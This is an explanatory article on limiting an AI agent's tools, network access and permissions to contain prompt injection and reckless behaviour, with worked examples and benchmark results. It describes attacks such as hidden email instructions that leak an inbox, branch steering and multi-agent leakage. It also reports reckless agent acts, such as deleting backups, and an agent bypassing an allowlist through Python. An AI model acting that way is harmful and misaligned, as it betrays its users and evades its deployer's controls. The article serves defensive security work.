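# Restricting an AI agent's tools and permissions to contain a known flaw in its model

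## What a deployer can restrict when the model itself cannot be fixed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks step by step, with some independence, by calling tools. A tool is an operation the agent can request, such as reading a file, running code, sending an email or making a payment. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, chooses its job and sets its permissions but usually cannot change the model. If someone discloses a weakness in the model's behaviour and nobody has a complete fix, the deployer can either switch the agent off or keep it running and restrict what it can do. Such restrictions have long been used in computer security, but applying them to language models is fairly new.

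### The agent loop and who controls each part

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model this request and a description of each available tool. The model answers with structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, perhaps an email search with the event's name as the query. Nothing happens outside the model until the harness checks the proposed call against whatever rules apply and runs the search. The harness then adds the results to the model's context (the text the model works from), and the model proposes the next call, repeating the cycle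 until the file is saved.

The model acts only through the harness, so a rule there applies whatever led the model to make a request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that the harness should authorise each tool call separately instead of relying on one broad credential granted at the start. They would require authorisation for reads as well as writes, which is sensible because a read that looks harmless can also bring in hostile text.

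Control over the loop is split between several parties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an AI industry body, distinguishes five:

- Developers are responsible for the underlying model. They can train it to resist attacks, or to rank a deployer's instructions above text from strangers.
- Tooling and harness providers supply the parts that connect a model to the world.
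- Deployers can isolate the environment in which the agent runs, limit its access, validate inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs.
- Users decide what to use the agent for, and grant or revoke permissions.
- Third parties, such as merchants and host websites, meet the agent from outside and may be able to detect how much authority it has.

Only the model's developer can repair the model. The deployer mostly controls the execution environment and tool access, a layer that the Frontier Model Forum considers well suited to conventional, deterministic controls. This layer also determines how far the damage spreads. An injected instruction that achieves little against a tightly isolated agent with narrow tools could leak data from an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords. In practice, this division of control is probably less clear, since a company that buys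 a finished agent can change only the settings that the harness provider chose to expose.

### Two kinds of known flaw

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent follows them, collecting sensitive messages from the inbox and forwarding them to the attacker.

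This is hard to train away because agents are supposed to pick up instructions as they work. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. It finds that the issue depends on a second one and decides to summarise both, which would please most users. Tool documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. Whether a new instruction is an attack depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task, but the model receives both legitimate and malicious instructions as text in its context.

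The other kind of flaw can cause harm without an attacker. A model can pursue a legitimate task recklessly and exceed the limits its user had in mind, for example by deleting backups when asked to free some disk space. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent may fulfil a benign request in a way the user did not intend, and that many of the same controls are relevant to this problem. Several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 were of this kind.

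The difference matters when a deployer chooses defences. A filter that searches incoming text for hidden commands does nothing about recklessness, which involves no hidden command. A cap on payments works against both flaws because the harness refuses any payment over the cap, whatever prompted it. However, an attacker can study the cap and craft requests that fit under it, and a reckless agent may respond to a refusal by trying another tool to reach its goal.

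### Why the fix may take months, or never come

Ordinary software also has a gap between disclosure and repair. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that a patch may arrive days, weeks or months after a flaw is announced, and will never arrive for software past its support date. Once a patch is available, an organisation may still have to test it, wait for a scheduled outage or satisfy a regulator before installing it. According to the guide, only patching or upgrading can completely eliminate a vulnerability without removing functionality, so any other measure either leaves the flaw in place or takes functionality away from the user.

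NIST separates emergency mitigation, which protects a system temporarily until a patch is available, from the long-term isolation of assets that nobody can readily patch. Reckless behavior in one model version may need only emergency mitigation, if the developer can reduce it through training in the next version and the deployer has time to retest. Prompt injection seems closer to a case for long-term isolation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the explanation from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a language model predicts the next token from the text so far, with "no inherent distinction between 'data' and 'instruction'". Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a website visitor's input as a command, by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no such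 separation to enforce.

Recent news suggests that models still cannot be made safe from prompt injection. In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, still called it an "unresolved problem". In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that had each broken agents in a different way within ten days, including by poisoning an agent's memory. More training is not a dependable fix. In November, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reported that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and that a bigger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

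Training is still useful, since a model that resists most attacks is better than one that resists few. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that "train the model to never do X" gives a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs. If a gatekeeper is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and compensating controls

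The basic rule for limiting a component that may go wrong is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule's main purpose was to limit the damage from "an accident or error", so it fits a reckless agent as well as a hijacked one. They also argued that because no one knows how to build a system without flaws, designers should aim for fewer and less serious ones, and this applies to AI agents too.

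Three of their other principles apply to agents almost unchanged. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, so no tool call can bypass the harness. Separation of privilege requires two keys instead of one, so that a single accident or deception is not enough to gain access. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses whatever nobody has expressly permitted. Mistakes in a list of permitted actions are easier to notice because they tend to block something legitimate and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed.

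Applying least privilege to an agent is hard because the permissions it needs change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on GitLab issue 745. It should be able to open that page and write in the comment box, but have no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. Working out new permissions for each request is risky because the agent's context may by then contain text from strangers. If an agent does one narrow, recurring job, its deployer can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the permissions in advance.

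Least privilege limits how much authority a component has, but a component can still misuse authority it legitimately needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

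The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but in Hardy's analysis it became wrong when the operators added the licence. The compiler then had authority from both its operators and its user, and could not specify which authority it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. A user can direct the compiler's output to a file only by supplying a token for that file.

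An agent under prompt injection is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy example. It holds the user's authority and uses it on behalf of a stranger whose text it has read. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". It argues that they, unlike a classical confused deputy, cannot be repaired, so designers should reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for the technology. That seems right about the model, but too pessimistic if applied to the harness, which is ordinary software and can still keep authorities separate as Hardy wanted.

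The third term, "compensating controls", comes from compliance work. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* defines them as measures that an organisation uses in place of standard controls it cannot implement, intended to give "equivalent or comparable protection". They may be temporary. The organisation has to explain why it could not use the standard control and how the substitute meets the need, then assess and accept the risk of using the substitute. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, gives the typical case of an old system that its owner cannot update in *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*.

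Writers on agents often use the phrase more loosely, for any measure that lowers the risk from a flaw without removing the flaw. That sense is more useful here, but it leaves out the hard part of NIST's definition. Taking away an agent's email tool lowers a risk, but it takes separate evidence to show that this protects as well as using a model without the flaw.

### The available restrictions

An agent's capability exposure is the set of actions with real consequences that it could take if its flaw were triggered. Each restriction below shrinks that set in a different way but leaves some risk.

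| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a tool | Every call to that tool | The same effect through another tool, such as code that sends a message |
| Read-only scoping | Changing, sending or deleting anything through that tool | Reading everything in scope and passing it on by some other route |
| Limits on arguments | Unlisted recipients, amounts over a cap, files outside a folder | Harmful calls within the limits, including many small ones |
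| Network limits | Connections to addresses not on the list | Misuse of permitted addresses, and damage inside the isolated environment |
| Separate sessions or credentials | Text read in one session drawing on authority held in another | Harm within a single session, or through whatever passes between them |
| Approval gates | The gated action, until a person or reviewing model allows it | Mistaken approvals, and every action without a gate |

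The Frontier Model Forum applies several of these restrictions to its email agent. A deployer could let the agent process mail only from trusted senders, narrow its access to the inbox, or allow outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Each restriction would block the attack at a different step. Meta's Rule of Two generalises this by forbidding any single agent to have everything such an attack requires.

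A restriction has to be enforced outside the model. If the agent's instructions forbid payments over £500, the flawed model still has to follow them, and injected text can persuade it not to. The harness can enforce the same limit by comparing two numbers. Approval gates fall between the two. The harness reliably holds the action back, but a person who may be tired or a second model that may be fooled decides whether to release it. The idea predates language models. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before access.

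Limits on a tool's arguments also require arguments that a rule can interpret. A payment tool takes an amount and a payee, and a rule can refer to both. When an agent operates a browser, its clicks and keystrokes don't provide such arguments. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce, which do show the action being taken. The problem is worse for a tool that runs code, because its one argument is an arbitrary program. For that tool, the deployer has to rely on limits on the network and the file system.

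The "many small ones" in the table are a gap because a harness that judges each call separately can approve fifty payments whose total nobody would have approved. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such aggregates among the main problems that existing mechanisms don't solve.

### The invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. Invoices arrive by email. The agent matches each one against the company's records, checks the arithmetic, writes to the supplier if something is off, and pays if nothing is. It has five tools:

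- `read_email` opens any message or attachment in the accounts inbox.
- `read_ledger` looks up orders, past payments and suppliers' bank details.
- `run_code` runs short programs, mainly to add up line items and read spreadsheets, on a machine with an open internet connection.
- `send_email` sends a message to any address.
- `pay_supplier` transfers a given amount to a given bank account.

At first, the company has set no restrictions. All five tools share one session and one set of credentials, payments have no cap, and no one approves anything. The inbox has to accept mail from strangers because new suppliers write to it, so anyone who knows the address can send text to the model.

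The company rents the model and cannot retrain it. The developer has disclosed that the model is vulnerable to prompt injection but has given no date for a fix.

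## What can be proved from the design of a restricted agent

The company can prove that the invoice agent cannot cause certain harms, even though nobody can promise that the model inside it will ignore a hostile email. The proof must assume nothing about how the model behaves.

Defences that rely on the model have a poor record. Simon Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of posts by the programmer who coined the term, describes an October 2025 paper in which researchers attacked 12 published defences. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. By repeatedly adjusting their attacks, the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Unlike those original results, a proof from the agent's design doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried, though it holds only under certain conditions.

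### An absent tool cannot be misused

Suppose the harness runs only the tools on a list V. Let R(V) be everything that any sequence of calls to those tools, with any arguments, could cause. If a harm lies outside R(V), no output of the model can cause it. This holds whether the model is reckless or hijacked, however cleverly an attacker words the injection. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, contrast restricting tools with guardrails, which check an action after the model has attempted it.

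The argument holds only if every route to the action goes through the harness's check, the agent cannot change the check, and no remaining tool can do the same thing.

Hiding a tool does not satisfy the first condition, because a harness might leave `pay_supplier` out of the tool descriptions it sends to the model but still run a call to it. An injected email can supply the tool's name. Iyer and Babu therefore assume that the harness refuses every call to a tool outside the visible list. The model can also leak data without calling a tool. If the window that displays the agent's answers loads images automatically, the model can write an image address that contains the data, and the harness has no call to check.

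The second condition fails if, for example, an agent with permission to write files can edit the file that lists its own permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues catalogue 11 real attacks and class one of them, an attack on the coding agent Amp that led to arbitrary command execution, as a failure of tamper resistance. A second model that reviews the first may be worth having, but it can't serve as the check in a proof of this kind because a model offers only a statistical guarantee.

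The third condition takes the most work to establish because the deployer has to know everything that each remaining tool can do, including undocumented effects. For example, an agent that has lost its tool for deleting files can still destroy a file by overwriting it. Checking every tool is manageable when there are five, but much harder when the agent picks tools from public collections. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

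### Why a code interpreter usually breaks the argument

A tool such as `send_email` has a narrow set of effects, but `run_code` can do anything a program can do on that machine. With an open internet connection, it can upload a file, send mail through an outside service or call a payment system's interface if it can find the password. If `send_email` is removed from the invoice agent but `run_code` is left unchanged, almost nothing can be proved about what can leave the company.

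A deployer who needs the interpreter has to base the proof on the machine it runs on instead of the list of tools. If the machine has no network connection, no stored credentials and no files in common with other systems, a hostile program can only waste computing time and return misleading text to the model. The isolation must then meet the same three conditions: the program must be unable to bypass it, alter it or reach the outside through another channel. These restrictions limit very little of what an agent can do if it uses code to add up line items.

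Many deployers prefer a partial restriction, such as a list of permitted commands, but experiments have found ways around such lists. Partial network access also protects less than it appears to. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a sandbox that permits outgoing mail, where an injected prompt can still cause the agent to send out sensitive data in a plausible email. The sandbox lets the email through because it checks only whether the connection is allowed.

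### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Working out R(V) tool by tool is laborious, so practitioners also use coarser rules about combinations of capabilities. The best known comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent collect the private data and send it to them. This attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

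A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The connector could read private projects, read public issues that anyone can write, and publish changes where an outsider could see them. When researchers report such attacks, vendors usually respond by closing the channel that the data left through. Willison calls the possible ways out "almost limitless" and counts even a link that the user might click, so closing every channel is difficult.

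The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, widens the third element to include any change of state, such as a payment or a deletion. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
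- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable form of validation.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an inbox assistant open to the same attack as the Frontier Model Forum's email agent. The fixes, one for each property, are also similar. Email-Bot can accept mail only from trustworthy senders such as close friends, run without sensitive data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

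Some of these fixes support stronger proofs than others. A harness can check a recipient against a list and keep private data out of a test environment. A rule about trusted senders covers who sent a message but not who wrote the text in it, and a trusted sender may forward a stranger's words. Having a person check the draft depends on that person's attention, which is often weak.

Willison liked the rule but soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the overlap between untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe". He argued that an agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems can change only things of no consequence, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta then changed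 the label to "lower risk".

With Ayzenberg's reply, the rule still holds, but a lot now depends on which systems the deployer calls sensitive. A deployer who thinks only systems with secrets are sensitive could decide that a payment service holding no private data isn't, and then let an agent read mail from strangers and make payments.

Meta acknowledges other gaps. An agent can satisfy the rule and still make mistakes, hallucinate or hold excessive privileges, and a user can blindly confirm a warning. An injection can also put false information into the agent's answer. Agent mistakes are a large gap if the known flaw is recklessness. For example, one of Meta's approved designs is an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only filtered, trustworthy sources. The filtering should keep out most injections, but a reckless model could still break the systems it works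 on.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the email

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which lets an agent have all three properties but uses software to control how untrusted text can affect its actions. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

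1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable, so the privileged model never reads the text.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a value of the type that the program specified, here an email address.
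4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. The address inherits the email's tags because it came from the email. CaMeL's authors call these tags capabilities, although they describe a value and do not grant access as Hardy's tokens do.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags. In this case it sends the reminder only to a trusted address and otherwise asks the user.

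The first three steps follow a design that Willison proposed in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that, in his design, hostile text could still change the address that a correct plan relied on. The tags and policies are meant to catch such changes.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's sequence of tool calls stays within a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Text in an email can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a branch. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a related property in a formal model of such agents, namely that changing untrusted data cannot change any value the system treats as trusted.

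An attacker can still influence which of the planned branches the agent takes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so its plan needs many branches. They showed that misleading page content could steer the agent down a branch that was in the plan but served the attacker. Policies help less here because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that adding limits to each branch stopped all the tested steering attacks and kept 97% of utility on tasks without attacks.

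The guarantee for a single agent also does not extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outsider.

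They then prove that, under a mild assumption about what users may ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this gap if one tool returns untrusted data. Their repair passes data from tools through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read. On a benchmark they built, with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0% with the repair. The 0.2% is small because few of the benchmark's attacks used the gap, and an attacker who knew about it would use it every time.

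*Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that strong guarantees about information flow are hard to give in Python because of features such as exceptions, which redirect a program when an error occurs. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies require the user to approve too many actions, Willison expects the user to start saying yes to everything.

### How much work CaMeL can still do

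Fixing the plan in advance rules out tasks whose steps appear only in the material the agent reads. An agent told to "do what the ticket says" cannot plan until it has read the ticket. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full format descriptions to every tool.

Measurements of how much CaMeL limits an agent's useful work vary a good deal. AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, has 97 legitimate tasks involving office work, banking, Slack and travel. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on these tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29, compared with 59 for the paper's own competing design, though CaMeL also stopped all 629 attacks. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks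 shared among several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

None of these figures shows exactly what a deployer would lose. A team comparing CaMeL with its own system has little reason to tune CaMeL well, so 29 may be too low. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the security policies off, so their figures leave out whatever the policies would have blocked. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, under both CaMeL and their extension of it, 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the generated plan did not do what the user wanted. Stronger planners should fix many of those failures, but would probably help less with the 17 tasks that both systems blocked on security grounds.

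### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

Iyer and Babu's method, published in June 2026, changes the list of available tools as the task proceeds. Each tool i has a contract that states which facts it requires (Rᵢ), which facts it produces, how risky it is and which authorisation variables it needs (αᵢ). An authorisation variable is a fact such as `recipient_confirmed` or `payment_confirmed`. If s is the set of facts established so far, a tool of medium or high risk is admissible only when

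Rᵢ ⊆ s and αᵢ ⊆ s.

The harness gives the agent a tool only if the task has already established everything the tool needs to run and everything that authorises its use, and if the tool lies on the best path to the user's goal, scored by length and risk. For example, an agent asked to summarise an email never gets the sending tool, while one asked to reply gets it only after the recipient has been confirmed. If no trusted step can supply a missing authorisation, the harness withholds the tool and requests outside help.

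The method also measures how much danger is on offer at each step. For a set of visible tools V, the weighted attack surface is

WAS(V) = Σ risk(ρᵢ), summed over every tool i in V,

where ρᵢ is the tool's risk level and risk(ρᵢ) is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high. Iyer and Babu rate a tool as high risk if its effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, or if it transfers value. By that standard the invoice agent scores 12, with 4 each for `send_email`, `pay_supplier` and `run_code` with its internet connection. Removing `send_email` brings the score down to 8, yet the same data can still leave through `run_code`. The formula adds up dangerous tools and ignores whether one can substitute for another.

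The guarantee depends on what can set the authorisation variables. The admissibility test only checks whether `payment_confirmed` is in s, so it cannot distinguish a real confirmation from a forged one. Iyer and Babu therefore require that only trusted steps, such as a user's confirmation or a system check, can set such a variable. If the text of an email can set it, the attacker can authorise the tool and then tell the model to call it.

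They tested the method on RiskGate, a small synthetic benchmark with simulated tools, and wrote its tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves. Their test agent obeyed any injected instruction whose target tool was visible. Every attack succeeded when the agent could see all 100 tools, and 25% succeeded when it saw only the tools that the next step required. With the authorisation gates added, no attacks succeeded and the agent still finished every task. Seven commercial and open models gave the same results, 25% with only the required tools visible and zero with the gates added. When the injected text could forge the authorisation variables, the success rate with gates rose to 25%.

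The result of zero follows from the agent's design, because an agent cannot call a tool that the harness blocks, so the experiment mostly confirms that the software works as intended. The 25% also follows from the benchmark's design, because 20 of the 80 stress tasks contain a risky shortcut. Iyer and Babu have not yet tested the method on a benchmark written by someone else.

One choice in RiskGate looks risky for a real inbox. RiskGate treats reading an email as a trusted step that can set `recipient_confirmed`, assuming that the harness uses verified details about the message and ignores its text. But an attacker's message has genuine details too, so if the task calls for a reply, the sending tool would become available just after the agent had read the hostile text.

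### From a hostile email to a harm

The same kind of analysis works on the invoice agent without any special software. It starts with a list of the routes by which an email from a stranger could lead to a harm:

- **Direct payment:** the email persuades the model to call `pay_supplier` with the attacker's bank account.
- **Payment through code:** the model runs a program that contacts the payment system, if the program can reach the agent's shared credentials.
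- **Leak by email:** the model looks up suppliers' bank details with `read_ledger`, or opens other messages, and sends what it finds with `send_email`.
- **Leak through code:** the model puts the same data into a program that uploads it.
- **Deceptive message:** the model writes to a supplier or a colleague from the company's own address, perhaps asking for a change of bank details.
- **Attack on others:** the model runs a program that attacks outside computers from the company's machine.
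- **False invoice:** the email contains no instruction at all, only a wrong amount or a second copy of an old bill, and the agent pays it.

| Restriction | Routes it cuts | Routes it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing `send_email` | Leaks and deceptive messages through that tool | Leaks through code, mail sent by a program, every payment route |
| Making the ledger read-only | None of those listed, because `read_ledger` already only reads | All of them |
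| Paying only accounts listed in the ledger | Direct payment to a new account | False invoices from listed suppliers, payment through code, leaks |
| Cutting `run_code` off from the network | Leaks and payments through code, attacks on others | Everything that uses `send_email` or `pay_supplier` |
| Reading mail in a separate session that passes on only an invoice number, supplier number and amount | Injected instructions reaching the session that pays | False values in those three fields |
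| Requiring approval for each payment through `pay_supplier` | Direct payments and false invoices that the approver catches | Mistaken approvals, payment through code, leaks |

Some combinations of rows support a definite claim, though no single row makes the company safe. To prove that no email can make the agent pay an account missing from the ledger, the company needs the harness to check the payee and the code machine to have no network access or credentials. The agent must also be unable to change the ledger, even indirectly. It has no tool that writes to the ledger, but a colleague in accounts can edit it, and a deceptive message from the agent could persuade that colleague to add the attacker's account. The company therefore also has to limit `send_email` to suppliers' addresses.

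It is harder to show that the agent cannot leak data. With the network closed and outgoing mail limited to known suppliers, the agent cannot send data to a stranger, but it could still send data to a dishonest supplier. Keeping the ledger out of the session that writes emails would stop a supplier from receiving other firms' bank details, but the agent could then give less detail when it queries a bill.

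CaMeL's policies have a different problem here, because an invoice's amount always comes from the supplier's email. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data, so it would block every payment. The company could have the harness pay the amount on its own purchase order and hold any invoice that differs. If a supplier bills by the hour, the purchase order may not state an amount, and someone then has to take the supplier's word for it.

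### What the proofs leave out

All of these proofs concern which actions an agent can take, not whether it takes the right ones. Iyer and Babu state that their method does not prevent an agent from passing bad arguments to an authorised tool, or from misusing a high-risk tool after legitimate authorisation. For example, a payment of £9,400 to a real supplier who is owed £4,900 passes every check that covers only the tool and the payee. Recklessness is hard to exclude because a reckless agent usually does damage with tools it was supposed to have.

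Checks on single calls also miss harm that builds up over several. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. In one, the agent disconnected a computer before confirming that it was the right one, and in another it opened an incident ticket and never closed it. A simplified version of CaMeL, which judged calls one at a time, caught one of the seven. Their own system, which compares the whole plan with rules about order before anything runs, caught all seven. The researchers designed the plans to be ones CaMeL could not catch, so the result shows only that the gap exists. Rules about order would also need someone to anticipate each dangerous sequence, and adding up amounts across calls would need a separate rule.

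A proof assumes that the configuration is correct. If an administrator labels a dangerous tool as low risk, Iyer and Babu's gate never applies to it. Two people labelled the tools in their benchmark and disagreed on some of them, including whether creating a draft email is low or medium risk. They used the higher label in those cases, which is cautious but adds more gates. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admits that he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. Even a correct configuration can go out of date, since a provider's update may give an approved tool new powers without changing its name.

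## Experiments that remove tools or narrow their scope

A proof that an agent cannot cause some harm assumes that the harness enforces its restrictions correctly, and it does not measure how much useful work those restrictions prevent. Experiments can test the enforcement and measure the lost work. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) did both for coding agents by switching the restrictions in six widely used harnesses on and off.

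### The HarnessSecurity-Bench trials

A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands, so most of its power comes from a tool like the invoice agent's `run_code`. Zhu and colleagues prepared 23 coding tasks, each with a legitimate user request and an attack planted in the surrounding material. The attack is in documentation, configuration files, tool descriptions, database records or outside services, and is usually disguised as a routine step. In one task, the project's own files present copying a secret signing key as a required step before the agent can validate its work. The agent can finish every task without taking the attacker's step.

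The six harnesses, chosen from a survey of 40, were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six used the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, each time in a fresh container, for 2,500 trials in total. When they switched a restriction on or off, they kept everything else the same.

Programs that the agent could not access then checked the results. Utility here is the share of checks on the requested work that passed. The attack success rate is the share of checks for the attacker's intended effects that passed, such as whether a collecting server had received a planted secret. Both figures count checks instead of whole tasks, so an agent can score well on utility without delivering what the user asked for.

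Most of the restrictions already appeared in the invoice agent example. A command allowlist lets the agent run listed commands and refuses the rest or sends them for approval, while a denylist refuses listed commands and allows the rest. Path limits confine the agent to certain folders. External-tool permissions determine which tools it may call on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

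| Restriction | Harnesses compared | Utility, off → on | Change in points | Attack success, off → on | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network isolation | 6 | 90.9% → 66.4% | −24.5 | 57.1% → 0.8% | −56.3 |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 69.8% → 35.8% | −34.0 | 8.3% → 0.8% | −7.5 |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 99.2% → 97.7% | −1.5 | 98.1% → 50.0% | −48.1 |
| Command denylist | 4 | 94.6% → 99.8% | +5.2 | 41.7% → 1.3% | −40.4 |
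| Path limits | 4 | 81.6% → 81.9% | +0.3 | 95.0% → 46.9% | −48.1 |
| External-tool permissions | 6 | 73.3% → 73.9% | +0.5 | 82.2% → 54.2% | −28.1 |

Each restriction was tested on its own two to four tasks with its own attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the restrictions. The denylist's reduction, which makes it look far safer than the allowlist, came entirely from one task. In its other task, no attack succeeded even with the list off. A denylist also works only if it names what the attacker uses. The table's comparison omits gptme's built-in denylist because the researchers could not switch it off. On the task where the other lists did well, 24 of 30 attack checks succeeded against gptme's list. This result fits Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about lists of forbidden actions.

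Zhu and colleagues also tested a filter that scans tool output for hostile instructions. They could switch it on and off only in gptme, where it reduced successful attack checks from 16 to 14 out of 60. The filter looks for explicit injection phrases, but these attacks read like ordinary project instructions. The auto-approve setting, which skips confirmations, raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%.

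### Why some restrictions cost so much more than others

A restriction is expensive when legitimate and harmful work need the same capability. If only the harmful work needs it, the restriction costs little.

In the task called Dependency Lock Repair, blocking the attack also blocked part of the agent's legitimate work. The agent has to repair a project's list of software packages and install them from a registry, an online store of shared code. An attacker's command runs automatically during installation and sends data to an outside server. With Claude Code and an open network, every attack check succeeded and utility was 96%. With the network isolated, attack success fell to zero and utility to 76%. In one trial that the researchers traced, the harness blocked the connection to the registry, so the packages never arrived and the hidden command never ran. The agent's code still passed all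 four local checks, but the user did not get a working installation.

The totals for both network tasks show the same split. Of the 660 utility checks across the six harnesses, 480 concerned code that runs locally, and passes among these went from 437 to 436. The other 180 needed the network, and their passes fell from 163 to 2. The 24.5-point loss therefore mostly reflects the share of this benchmark's checks that need a connection, about 27%. The loss would be much smaller for an agent that rarely goes online and nearly total for one that spends the day on the web.

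A rule that permitted connections only to the registry's address might have worked better. The agent could still have downloaded its packages, but the harness would have blocked the connection to the attacker's server. The attacker would then have needed a way to send the data through the registry itself.

Read-only mode caused even greater losses, and 347 of the 367 lost checks required lasting changes to the project. Because an agent in this mode cannot save its changes, the mode suits reviewing code better than writing it. The trials also provide little evidence of how well read-only mode protects against attacks, since only 10 of 120 attack checks succeeded without it.

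The allowlist, the path limits and the external-tool permissions barely reduced useful work because they left open the commands, folders and tools that the tasks needed. Roughly half of the attack checks still succeeded, partly because the attacks could use what remained open. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked the attacker's program, but the agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the allowlist. Some of the permitted external-tool operations could also change protected data. A narrow restriction therefore lets some attacks through when they use the same capabilities as legitimate work, but a broader one prevents some of that work.

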